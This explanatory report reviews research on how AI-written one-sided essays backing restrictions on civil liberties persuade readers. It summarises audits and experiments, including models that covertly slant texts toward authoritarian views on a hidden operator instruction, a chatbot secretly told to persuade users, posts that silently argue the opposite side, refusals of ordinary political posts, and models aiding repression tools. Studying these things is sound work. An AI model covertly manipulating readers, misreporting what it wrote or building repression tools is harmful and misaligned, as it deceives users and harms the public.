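# How AI-written one-sided essays on civil liberties affect their readers

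## The question, the readers and how persuasion is measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude will usually write a persuasive essay for one side of a policy dispute when a user asks. Some of these essays support policies that narrow a civil liberty, such as freedom of speech, privacy, freedom of assembly or due process (the right to fair procedure before the state punishes someone). Such an essay is normally a one-sided message, meaning it gives only the arguments for its position. Psychologists and political scientists have studied one-sided messages for decades and have recently begun to test AI-written messages. This report covers how much such an essay persuades its readers, and whether that changes if the assistant adds a caveat, includes opposing arguments or declines to write it. Most of the evidence comes from related cases (other policies, shorter texts, conversations with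 chatbots), so much of the answer is inferred.

### An essay about cameras at protests

Suppose a user asks an assistant for an 800-word essay in favour of letting police use live facial recognition at protests. Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. In Britain, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the system immediately deletes an image if it matches nobody on the list. If there is a possible match, an officer decides whether to approach the person.

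An AI assistant could use accurate figures in a one-sided essay supporting live facial recognition at protests. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests in a year as a direct result of the technology, for offences that included rape and knife crime. The essay could cite that figure without adding that the arrests were not a test of cameras at protests. A writer who wants the reader's agreement will also talk about terrorism, where public support is higher. When the Home Office surveyed 3,920 people, 88% called live facial recognition acceptable for terrorist activity, compared with 56% for antisocial behaviour.

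The assistant can respond to the request in four ways: write the essay, write it with a caveat, include counterarguments in the essay itself, or refuse. A caveat is a note about the essay's limits, its one-sidedness or an objection it omits, such as that cameras might frighten some people away from lawful protests. Counterarguments can be answered or left unanswered, and research on two-sided messages has found that this choice matters.

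Who reads the result matters as much as what the assistant does. The requester knows that the essay argues one side because they asked for that. They see any caveat, and they may already have held the essay's view. A downstream reader sees the essay later, perhaps as a letter in a local newspaper or a post in a neighbourhood group, and usually without the conversation that produced it. If the requester copies only the essay, this reader won't see a caveat that the assistant placed underneath it, but will see any counterarguments in the body unless the requester cuts them out. If the assistant refuses, the downstream reader may see nothing, or may see an essay that the requester wrote alone or got from a different assistant.

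### Why "rights-restricting" is a description

The two sides very often disagree about whether a restriction is justified, which makes it hard to sort policies into those that erode rights and those that don't, and then ask about essays that support the first kind.

Facial recognition at protests is a good example, because the government wants to use the technology but accepts that police use of it could interfere with freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, including for people the police do not suspect of anything. The Home Office says such interference can be acceptable if it is "necessary" and "proportionate". Using it on footage of a violent assault in the crowd might meet that test, and the ministry is willing to consider using it before a protest if that would keep the event safe for most people. In November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog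 (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

In a letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, and seven other civil-liberties groups called on one English police force to halt its planned roll-out of facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). In the United States, however, majorities across racial and ethnic groups favoured police use of the technology to monitor protests, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022).

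"Rights-restricting" is a descriptive term for a policy that narrows a liberty such as speech, privacy, assembly or due process. It covers both a quarantine during an epidemic and a ban on opposition newspapers. An essay that raises support for such a policy has persuaded people, but a measure of opinion change cannot show whether it has also misled them.

### The standard experiment

Researchers measure whether an essay persuaded its readers by comparing groups. Asking readers whether it was persuasive works poorly, because people can admire a text without changing their opinion.

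Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran a typical version in late 2022. In the first of their three experiments, 1,203 Americans answered five questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about their support for a total ban on smoking in public places. The researchers then assigned them at random to groups. One group read a message of roughly 200 words supporting the ban, written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Two other groups read messages that people had written or selected, and a control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. Everyone then answered the five questions again.

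Random assignment balances politics, age and stubbornness between large enough groups, so a difference that appears after the reading comes from the text, apart from chance variation. The control text helps to a lesser extent, because both groups read something and answer the same questions twice, so boredom and repetition affect them equally. After adjusting for initial support, Bai and colleagues found that readers of the GPT-3 message ended 3.62 points above the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 1.92 to 5.32. In the second experiment, about an assault weapons ban, the effect was 1.81 points.

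The choice of participants can affect these numbers. The smoking experiment excluded anyone whose initial support was above 95, because their scores had almost no room to rise. Participants may also guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in online survey experiments, though they don't rule it out.

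Two other features of these studies matter more for the protest essay. The first is format. An essay is a fixed text, while much recent research on AI persuasion studies conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word text by the same model. That is a 41% advantage, which implies that the text alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A figure from a chatbot study will therefore probably overstate the effect of an essay.

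The second is that experimenters pay people to take part and put the message in front of them, whereas readers of a local newspaper are unpaid and can skip a letter about police cameras. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot for everyday use and secretly instructed it to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, 40% of those users never encountered a mention of basic income. An experiment like the one on smoking estimates the effect on people who have read the message. The average effect on a whole town would be smaller, because most of the town won't read it.

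### Points, d and r

Researchers report these effects in three units, and a reader who wants to compare studies has to convert between them.

The simplest measure is the percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average support, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who saw a message and people who did not. The 3.62 above is a percentage-point effect.

The standardized difference, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. It lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. The correlation, r, measures how closely the text a person received is related to their support afterwards. It is 0 when the text makes no difference and 1 when knowing which text a person received predicts their answer exactly. Reviews that pool many experiments often use r.

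For two groups of equal size, the conversions are:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

effect in points = d × standard deviation

If r is 0.10, the square root of 1 − r² is about 0.995, and d is 0.20 divided by 0.995, or about 0.20. With a standard deviation of 27 points, the effect is about 5 points. A standard deviation of 27 is realistic for a policy that divides people, since answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have one of about 29. It can be higher, and the results of Velez and colleagues on basic income imply about 34 on the same scale.

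| r | d | Points if the standard deviation is 27 | Points if it is 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 11.0 | 13.9 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that the text accounts for only 1% of the variation in people's answers. Yet the corresponding 5-point difference is larger than the increase in support for the smoking ban produced by the GPT-3 message. Most of the variation in political opinion comes from other influences over people's lives, so even a successful essay will account for little of it.

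The meaning of an effect size also depends on what the researchers compared. If r is 0.10 between an essay and an irrelevant text, the essay raised support by about 5 points. If r is 0.10 between a one-sided essay and a two-sided one, one essay moved readers about 5 points further than the other. That doesn't show how far either essay moved them, and both might have worked very well. Reviews of how to design a message mostly report comparisons between two messages, and people sometimes misread their small numbers as proof that persuasion barely works.

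### Why 3 points is not 3 people

If the protest essay raises average support by 3 points, it does not follow that 3 readers in 100 changed sides.

An average rise of 3 points among 100 readers can come about in different ways, and the average alone cannot show which one occurred. All 100 may have moved by 3 points. Then someone at 20 went to 23 and still opposes the policy, someone at 80 went to 83, and the only people who crossed the midpoint were the readers just below it, of whom there might be one or a dozen. Or ten readers may have moved by 30 points while the other ninety did not move. All ten changed sides if they started at 30, but none did if they started at 60. Or forty readers may have risen by 15 points while the essay irritated twenty so much that they fell by 15, and the remaining forty did not move. Measuring opinions before and after reading helps a little, but some of each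 person's change is noise, and nobody can observe what the same person would have thought after reading about skiing instead.

Velez and colleagues report both the average change in opinion and the change in votes for the same people. Besides the secretly persuasive chatbot, they tested a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. It moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. A five-point scale has four steps, so this is about 12 points out of 100. They then treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot, counting support as a yes and everything else as a no. The conversation shifted this vote by 21 percentage points. Evidently many people had been close enough to the cutoff between yes and no that a moderate change in opinion switched their vote. The estimated effect of the eight weeks of secret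 persuasion was 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on the five-point scale, and about 1 percentage point of the vote, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The same ambiguity affects research on newspaper opinion pieces, which are closer in form to an 800-word essay than a 200-word message is. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, report shifts of about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale, that lasted at least a month. In another summary of the study, Coppock and colleagues put the shifts at 10 to 20 percentage points, presumably by counting the readers who came to agree. If so, the 20 is a share of people and can't be compared directly with the 3.62 from the smoking experiment, which is a distance on a scale.

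### Careful readers and quick ones

Two readers can end up with the same new opinion for different reasons. The best-known account of this is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. The reference site TheorizeIt explains elaboration as how closely a person scrutinises the arguments in a message. People who scrutinise them closely take the central route and respond to the quality of the arguments. People who lack the time or interest take the peripheral route and rely on cues, and Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the source's apparent expertise, the number of arguments and the reader's mood as common ones. Opinions formed by the central route tend to last longer and hold up better against later counterarguments.

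Someone who requests the protest essay to prepare for a debate has a reason to weigh each argument in it. Someone scrolling past it on a phone may notice only that it is long, fluent and full of reasons, and AI systems can produce essays like that very easily. Under the model, caveats could also work in different ways. A note that the essay is one-sided is mostly a cue about how far to trust it, while a note that cameras may deter lawful protesters gives the reader an argument to think about. Inoculation uses both a cue and an argument, because it warns people of a persuasive attack and refutes a weak form of it in advance.

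Thinking harder about a message does not necessarily make it more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used language models to argue about controversial American issues, and designed some of the exchanges to make people think more carefully. Those exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This is only weak evidence against Petty and Cacioppo's model, which holds that close scrutiny makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Making a reader think harder about police cameras could therefore raise or lower their support, depending on how strong the essay's arguments seem to them.

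## Audits of what assistants write when asked

Researchers can audit whether assistants will write the essay about police cameras by sending the same list of requests to several models and counting how often each one complies. The result depends largely on what the user wants. Assistants almost always list the arguments that supporters of the cameras make when a user asks for that information. They usually write advocacy too, such as a letter that argues for the cameras in the user's own voice. Some assistants refuse every direct request to help build a tool of repression, such as a police official's request for help designing a system that picks protest organisers out of a crowd.

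### Arguments and Facebook posts

The audit closest to the camera essay comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that promotes freedom of expression. In *That Violates My Policies*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent 64 requests to each of eight models in August and September 2025. The requests were lawful but controversial, on subjects such as reparations for racism in the United States, transgender athletes in women's tournaments and blame for the war in Ukraine. Twenty-four were for the arguments of people who hold a position, and the other 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one.

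| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
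| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Six of the eight models accepted every request for arguments. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused some, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. Together, the eight models accepted about 94% of the requests for arguments and 77% of the requests for posts.

Companies may be more nervous about a post than a list of arguments, because a list attributes the views to other people, whereas a post is ready for the user to publish. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. An 800-word essay is also advocacy, but it looks more like homework than a campaign, so assistants might agree to write one somewhat more often than a Facebook post. This is a guess, since the audit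 did not include essays.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it declined the request or contradicted it. If the model wrote what the user wanted and added counterarguments, they counted the request as accepted. The 77% acceptance rate therefore includes an unknown number of answers that also gave the other side, so the share of purely one-sided posts could be a good deal lower.

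The percentages for single models are also rough. The researchers sent each request once, and a model can answer the same request differently the next time. With 40 posts, the margin of error on Claude Sonnet 4's 58% is about 15 percentage points either way, so it may not really have been more reluctant than GPT-5. All the requests were in English and went through the programming interface for software developers. Refusal rates were similar in a smaller check in the ordinary chat windows, with 12 requests per model.

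The change over time is larger than these errors. In February 2024 the same think tank tested models from three of the companies. Between that test and 2025, the share of requests for posts that the models accepted rose from 0% to 58% for Anthropic, from 33% to 85% for Google and from 56% to 68% for OpenAI. The list of requests had also grown, which could explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to more than half. Meta has reported a similar trend in its own tests, where refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4.

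### Posts that argue the wrong side

A model can also accept a request and then write something other than what was asked. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for this in a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They used language models to turn 50 headlines from popular American news sites into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to answer each question both ways and to write a social media post for each side. None of the models refused any of these requests.

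The direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but the posts were less reliable. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had to write a post arguing that the answer was no, 22% of their posts argued yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this only 3% of the time.

Five of the questions were about free speech, and GPT-4o switched sides on four of the five posts that should have argued against free speech. One question was whether suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. A post arguing "no" has to defend the suspension. DeepSeek's did, beginning "Academic freedom isn't a free pass to spread harmful rhetoric", but GPT-4o wrote a post against silencing educators.

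Other results from Greene and Shapiro don't fit the conclusion that GPT-4o avoids arguing for restrictions on liberty. All four models wrote every post requested in favour of the proposals that the researchers classed as authoritarian reform, which covered 17 questions. They also wrote posts in favour of sending the National Guard to put down riots in California. DeepSeek, which had defended the professor's suspension, argued the opposite side when asked to support banning the Free Palestine Movement from public gatherings. The models' responses seem to have depended on the particular subject, and five questions about free speech are too few to estimate a rate.

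Greene and Shapiro worry that users may not know about the switch, because they get no message about it. A user who reads the post will probably notice that it argues the opposite of what they wanted. The risk is greater when a program generates posts in bulk and nobody reads them before they go out.

### Instructions to persuade

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave models a more explicit instruction, to persuade a user of a given statement. A second model played a user who strongly disagreed, and another judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it worked. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers terrible, such as mass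 murder.

Every model argued for the harmless statements, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some of the controversial ones. Compliance was higher than for the Facebook posts. One likely reason is that the instruction described the conversation as a research study, which gave the request a respectable purpose. The format also differed from an essay because the model was replying to someone who objected.

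Kowal and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would argue for the terrible acts and whether it would help with them. It tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases but refused all 100 requests for help. Its safeguards evidently covered practical assistance much better than persuasion.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fewer than 10% of the terrible acts. They also refused 15% to 20% of the requests about conspiracy theories and human control, which earlier models from the two companies had almost never refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly everything, although its rate on the terrible acts fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high.

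Together with the Facebook posts, this suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become more willing to argue ordinary controversial positions and less willing to argue for atrocities. Police cameras at protests are an ordinary controversy, since a government is proposing safeguards for them and majorities in the United States support them. The models' growing reluctance to argue for atrocities is therefore weak evidence that an assistant would now refuse the camera essay.

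### Help with building the system

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether five models would provide officials with tools of repression, which is more practical help than writing an essay. The requests, tested in March 2026, were inspired by the methods of historical authoritarian governments. When the requests were direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Language models scored the answers, and "resisted" includes answers that pushed back on the harmful part of a request but didn't refuse all of it.

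One of these requests, for a system that would use facial recognition to disrupt protests and identify their organisers, involved the same technology as the camera essay. GPT-5.4 declined, saying the system would "enable mass surveillance, repression, and targeted abuse". This refusal is little evidence of how an assistant would respond to a request for the essay, because few people would defend the system's purpose. An essay in favour of using cameras to find people wanted for violent crimes has an ordinary political purpose, even if its critics think the cameras would also frighten lawful protesters.

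DeepSeek V3.2 complied with a request for a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would punish citizens for joining unauthorised protests. It complied with Hall's direct requests about as often as its predecessor agreed to write Facebook posts. The gap is much wider for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of the posts, while the later Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every direct request for repression. Companies therefore differ a lot in whether their models distinguish between advocacy and assistance.

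Hall tested the newest models in any of these audits, but their makers have released others since. Acceptance of the Facebook posts changed so much in eighteen months that the exact percentages for 2025 are probably out of date.

### Slant that the user did not ask for

In the audits described so far, the user always chose the side. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested what models write when the user doesn't. The study gave 17 models 1,000 neutrally worded writing tasks about politics, such as a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. Another model judged whether each text expressed any of three attitudes without enough criticism: support for harming people when an authority approves, deference to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. These attitudes cover more than support for rights-restricting policies, because a text can praise tradition without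 calling for limits on anyone's freedom.

The judge makes mistakes, and these matter when authoritarian texts are rare. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, a model that never writes anything authoritarian will still appear to do so 2% of the time. Einwiller and colleagues therefore measured the judge's errors on texts that people had labelled, and corrected for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

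If the judge flags 4% of a model's texts, catches 61% of the authoritarian ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, an estimated 5% of the texts are authoritarian ((0.04 − 0.01) / (0.61 − 0.01)).

After this correction, the models' rates ranged from about 1% to 7.7%. Assistants seldom express authoritarian views in response to neutral requests, but a person who asks about politics every day would encounter some.

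The researchers then instructed the models to promote authoritarian views secretly. They put this instruction in the system prompt, which an application's operator writes and users normally don't see. The rate rose sharply in 15 of the 17 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to follow the instruction, and YandexGPT 5 wrote much as it had before.

If an application's operator has added such a prompt, a user who asks for a neutral briefing gets a slanted text without knowing it. Unlike the person who requests the camera essay, this user knows no more about the slant than someone who reads the text later.

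### Agreeing with a restriction

Some researchers ask models whether they approve of restrictions instead of asking them for an essay. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They translated these into seven other languages, making 1,152 in total, and scored eleven models' responses from 1 (strongly reject the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

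All eleven models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. Most endorsed few restrictions in normal times, and more when the government had declared an emergency, especially after a natural disaster. A user who describes a riot or a flood may therefore get a more favourable assessment of the same restriction. The models also accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

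But a model's stated approval can be a poor guide to what it writes. Einwiller and colleagues also gave their models questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes. Across 14 models, the correlation between multiple-choice answers and the authoritarian content of their writing was 0.01, though with so few models the true value could lie anywhere from −0.47 to 0.61. Answers in the models' own words correlated more strongly with that content, at 0.65, but this estimate is also very imprecise.

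In their most relevant test, Samway and colleagues told each model to be a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this changed the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 without that instruction and close to 5 as a defender of authority. I read this as a measure of how easily a user can obtain a one-sided text, rather than of what the models favour.

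Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, scoring only 2.4 even as a defender of government authority. But it accepted every request for arguments and 58% of the requests for Facebook posts, so it can evidently decline to endorse restrictions and still write advocacy for many positions.

### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's rules treat balance as a default that the user can change. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". The blogger Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 Model Spec by who has authority over them. Users have authority over the rules to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Someone who wants only the case for cameras can therefore ask for it. The list also includes a rule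 against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, which could apply if someone asked for a different version of the essay for each group of voters.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: care, avoiding harm, fidelity to what people intend, honesty, and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

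Faithfulness to the user's intent favours writing the camera essay as requested. The principle of human agency is harder to apply because the essay affects two people. It helps the requester argue for what they believe, but a reader who sees only one side might understand the issue less well. A caveat at the end would serve the requester, who needs it less than the reader does.

Anthropic has a usage policy for its customers, separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recorded in September 2025 that the usage policy forbade creating and spreading misleading information about laws, regulations and procedures. An essay claiming that police delete every image immediately would arguably break this rule, since British police delete an image immediately only when there is no match. An essay that gives accurate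 arrest figures but leaves out the objections probably would not break it.

The terms of xAI, which makes Grok, come closer to protecting readers because they require users not to mislead people about the nature and source of the model's output. But this duty falls on the user, and the assistant cannot see whether a letter to a newspaper discloses that an AI wrote it.

### From compliance to persuasion

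Few of the requests in these audits were for advocacy about civil liberties. The Facebook posts mostly concerned history, race, war and elections. Greene and Shapiro included five questions about free speech. Samway and colleagues covered the subject better, since seven of the 24 rights they studied concern privacy, expression, assembly or fair legal process, but they asked models to assess a restriction rather than argue for one. The estimate that an assistant will usually write the camera essay is therefore an extrapolation from other controversial subjects. The extrapolation is fairly safe for most of the models, but less so for the few that refused many posts.

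None of these researchers measured whether the texts changed a human reader's opinion. Kowal and colleagues counted attempts to persuade rather than successes, partly because it would be unethical to try to talk real people into terrorism. Another language model played the person being persuaded. Grok 4 wrote all 40 of the Facebook posts it was asked for, but the audit doesn't show how many readers, if any, they would have persuaded.

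## Research on one-sided and two-sided messages

A user who is uneasy about a one-sided essay on police cameras could ask the assistant to address the other side as well. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how addressing the other side affects persuasion, using texts that people wrote. On average, essays that raise an objection and answer it persuade readers slightly more than essays that ignore it, while essays that raise it without answering it usually persuade them slightly less.

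### Soldiers and the war with Japan

Early in 1945 the US Army worried that soldiers expected a quick victory over Japan once Germany surrendered. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who did research for the army, tested two recorded talks on the subject and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Both talks argued that the war would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances across the Pacific. The other gave the same reasons but also discussed opposing points, such as Japan's naval losses. According to *The Communication*, a textbook chapter, the experiment had two groups of 214 soldiers and a control group of 197.

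The talks did about equally well overall, but their effects differed when the researchers divided the soldiers by their earlier opinion and by their schooling. The table gives the net share of soldiers who moved towards expecting a longer war, compared with the control group.

| Soldiers | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
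| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

These results led to the advice, still repeated in textbooks, to give one side to people who already agree or have little schooling, and both sides to opponents and the educated. The evidence for the part about schooling was always weak. Splitting 214 soldiers in two leaves about a hundred in each group, and chance alone can produce a gap of about 13 points between groups of that size. The gaps for schooling were only slightly more, at 14 and 15 points. The 29-point gap among soldiers who had expected a long war is too big to dismiss as chance, but later research has not confirmed the pattern as a general rule.

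Japan surrendered about three months after Germany did, so both talks had persuaded soldiers of something false. The two-sided talk misled more of the men who had expected a short war, and so had been closer to the truth, than the one-sided talk did.

### A reply one week later

Lumsdaine and Irving Janis studied what happens when the audience later hears the other side. In an experiment they published in 1953, high-school students listened to either a one-sided or a two-sided talk claiming that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. A week later, half of the students heard a second talk that argued the opposite.

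Among students who heard no reply, a net 64% of the one-sided group and 69% of the two-sided group moved towards the first talk's position. Among those who heard the reply, the figures were 2% and 61%. This result helped to inspire later work on inoculation.

If the camera essay is published as a letter in a local newspaper, an opponent may well reply the following week. A letter that has already addressed the objection about lawful protesters might keep more of its effect on readers after that reply. But the gap would probably be much smaller than 59 points. Few of the students can have known much about Soviet bomb production, so the reply was probably new to them, whereas most adults have already heard that cameras threaten privacy.

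Both experiments compared only two versions of a talk, so they can't separate the effect of mentioning an objection from the effect of answering it.

### Answered and unanswered objections

Allen (1991) pooled the results of many experiments in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* and found that researchers had been using "two-sided" for two different kinds of text. Refutational messages, which state opposing arguments and answer them, persuaded more than one-sided messages. Non-refutational messages, which mention opposing arguments but leave them unanswered, persuaded less. Allen and colleagues (1990) had already compared all three kinds directly in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, using 17 messages, and found the same ranking.

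Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 experiments with 20,111 participants. He reports the average effects as correlations in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). The last two columns of the table below convert them to points on a 100-point scale, using standard deviations of 27 and 34.

| Compared with a one-sided message | Experiments | Average r | Points (27) | Points (34) |
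|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational two-sided | 42 | 0.08 | +4.3 | +5.5 |
| Non-refutational two-sided | 65 | −0.05 | −2.7 | −3.4 |

The effects of the two kinds of two-sided message differ by about 7 points, but they cancel out almost exactly when a researcher averages all 107 experiments. The overall correlation is −0.002, which could be mistaken for proof that sidedness makes no difference.

Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection without answering it are less persuasive than one-sided messages. In advertisements, O'Keefe found no reliable difference between the two. The average of −0.05 includes advertisements, so the loss of persuasiveness for a political essay is probably somewhat larger than 2.7 points.

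Neither meta-analysis supports the old rule that one-sided messages work better on people who already agree and two-sided messages work better on everyone else. Allen expected the audience's initial attitude to change which message worked better, but found that it did not. O'Keefe found that initial position and education made little difference. An assistant that used this rule to choose between one-sided and two-sided essays would be relying mainly on evidence from a few hundred soldiers.

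Two recent experiments fit this pattern, one for each kind of two-sided message. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe, while the refutational correction acknowledged common worries about its risks and then answered them. Readers then rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.34 after the one-sided correction and 5.65 after the refutational one, a difference equivalent to about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The refutational correction's advantage did not differ significantly whether the corrections were attributed to a chatbot, a health authority or no particular source. The experiment had no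 group without a correction, so it shows only which version worked better.

Liekefett and Becker (2026), in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, studied Germans who believed in homeopathy. In their third experiment, with 516 people, one group read only that the evidence as a whole shows homeopathy is no better than a placebo. Four other groups also read about individual studies that supported it. The text did not explain what was wrong with those studies and countered them only indirectly, by pointing to the rest of the evidence. Three of the four two-sided versions changed significantly fewer minds than the one-sided text.

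In the exception, participants read about the favourable studies first, then rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was, and only then learned what the evidence as a whole showed. Having just called the research trustworthy, they may have found it awkward to reject its conclusion. Without the rating in the middle, the order of the two parts made no significant difference. People don't normally rate anything partway through reading an essay, so the less successful versions are the better guide to an ordinary essay's effects.

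### How much one essay can differ from the average

The 4-point advantage of refutational essays is an average, so a particular essay may do better or worse than that. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) re-analysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 experiments, of choices that writers make, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. They calculated a prediction interval for each choice. A 95% prediction interval, unlike a confidence interval, gives the range in which the result of the next similar experiment will probably fall.

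The prediction interval for all two-sided messages compared with one-sided messages ran from −0.277 to 0.273. With a standard deviation of 27 points, the next experiment could plausibly favour either version by about 15 points. Some of that spread comes from mixing two-sided messages that answer objections with ones that don't, but probably not all of it. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages for more specific conditions, such as a particular type of content or audience, and 90 of them had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative values.

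Even when the two researchers picked the specific condition with the most consistent results for each choice, the typical interval was 0.40 wide. For refutation, with an average of 0.08, an interval that wide would run roughly from −0.12 to 0.28. One refutational essay might do 7 points worse than its one-sided counterpart and another 16 points better.

This fits poorly with the consistent ranking that Allen and colleagues found across their 17 messages. But 17 messages from one research team are likely to resemble each other more than 107 experiments from many teams do, so the wider spread is the safer guide to an untested essay. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that the averages may also be too high if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no difference.

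Sidedness also had the smallest average effect of all 30 choices, although much of that is because opposite effects cancelled out. Even the effect of refutation, at 0.08, is much smaller than that of including more evidence, at 0.225 (about 12 points), or stronger arguments, at 0.190 (about 10 points). An assistant that finds better evidence for the cameras will probably gain more support for them than one that only adds a paragraph about their critics.

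### Why answering an objection might help

One common explanation is that readers discount an advocate's message because they expect the advocate to hide inconvenient facts. An advocate who brings up the other side seems more honest and therefore more credible. Allen calls this the discounting hypothesis and concludes that the meta-analysis supports it.

Credibility can't be the whole explanation. A writer who admits an objection without answering it is at least as candid as one who answers it, yet on political subjects the unanswered objection makes the message less persuasive. Credibility works better as an explanation for advertising. People don't expect a seller to mention a product's flaws, and Liekefett and Becker cite earlier findings that two-sided advertisements make the source more credible. The added trust could offset the damage from mentioning the flaw.

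Younis (2026) tested this more directly in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*. Participants read short exchanges in which two speakers argued for different charities. The second speaker restated the first one's case accurately, distorted it or didn't mention it, and then gave the same argument every time. Three separate groups of 200 people rated the second speaker's trustworthiness, the reasonableness of the reply and its persuasiveness.

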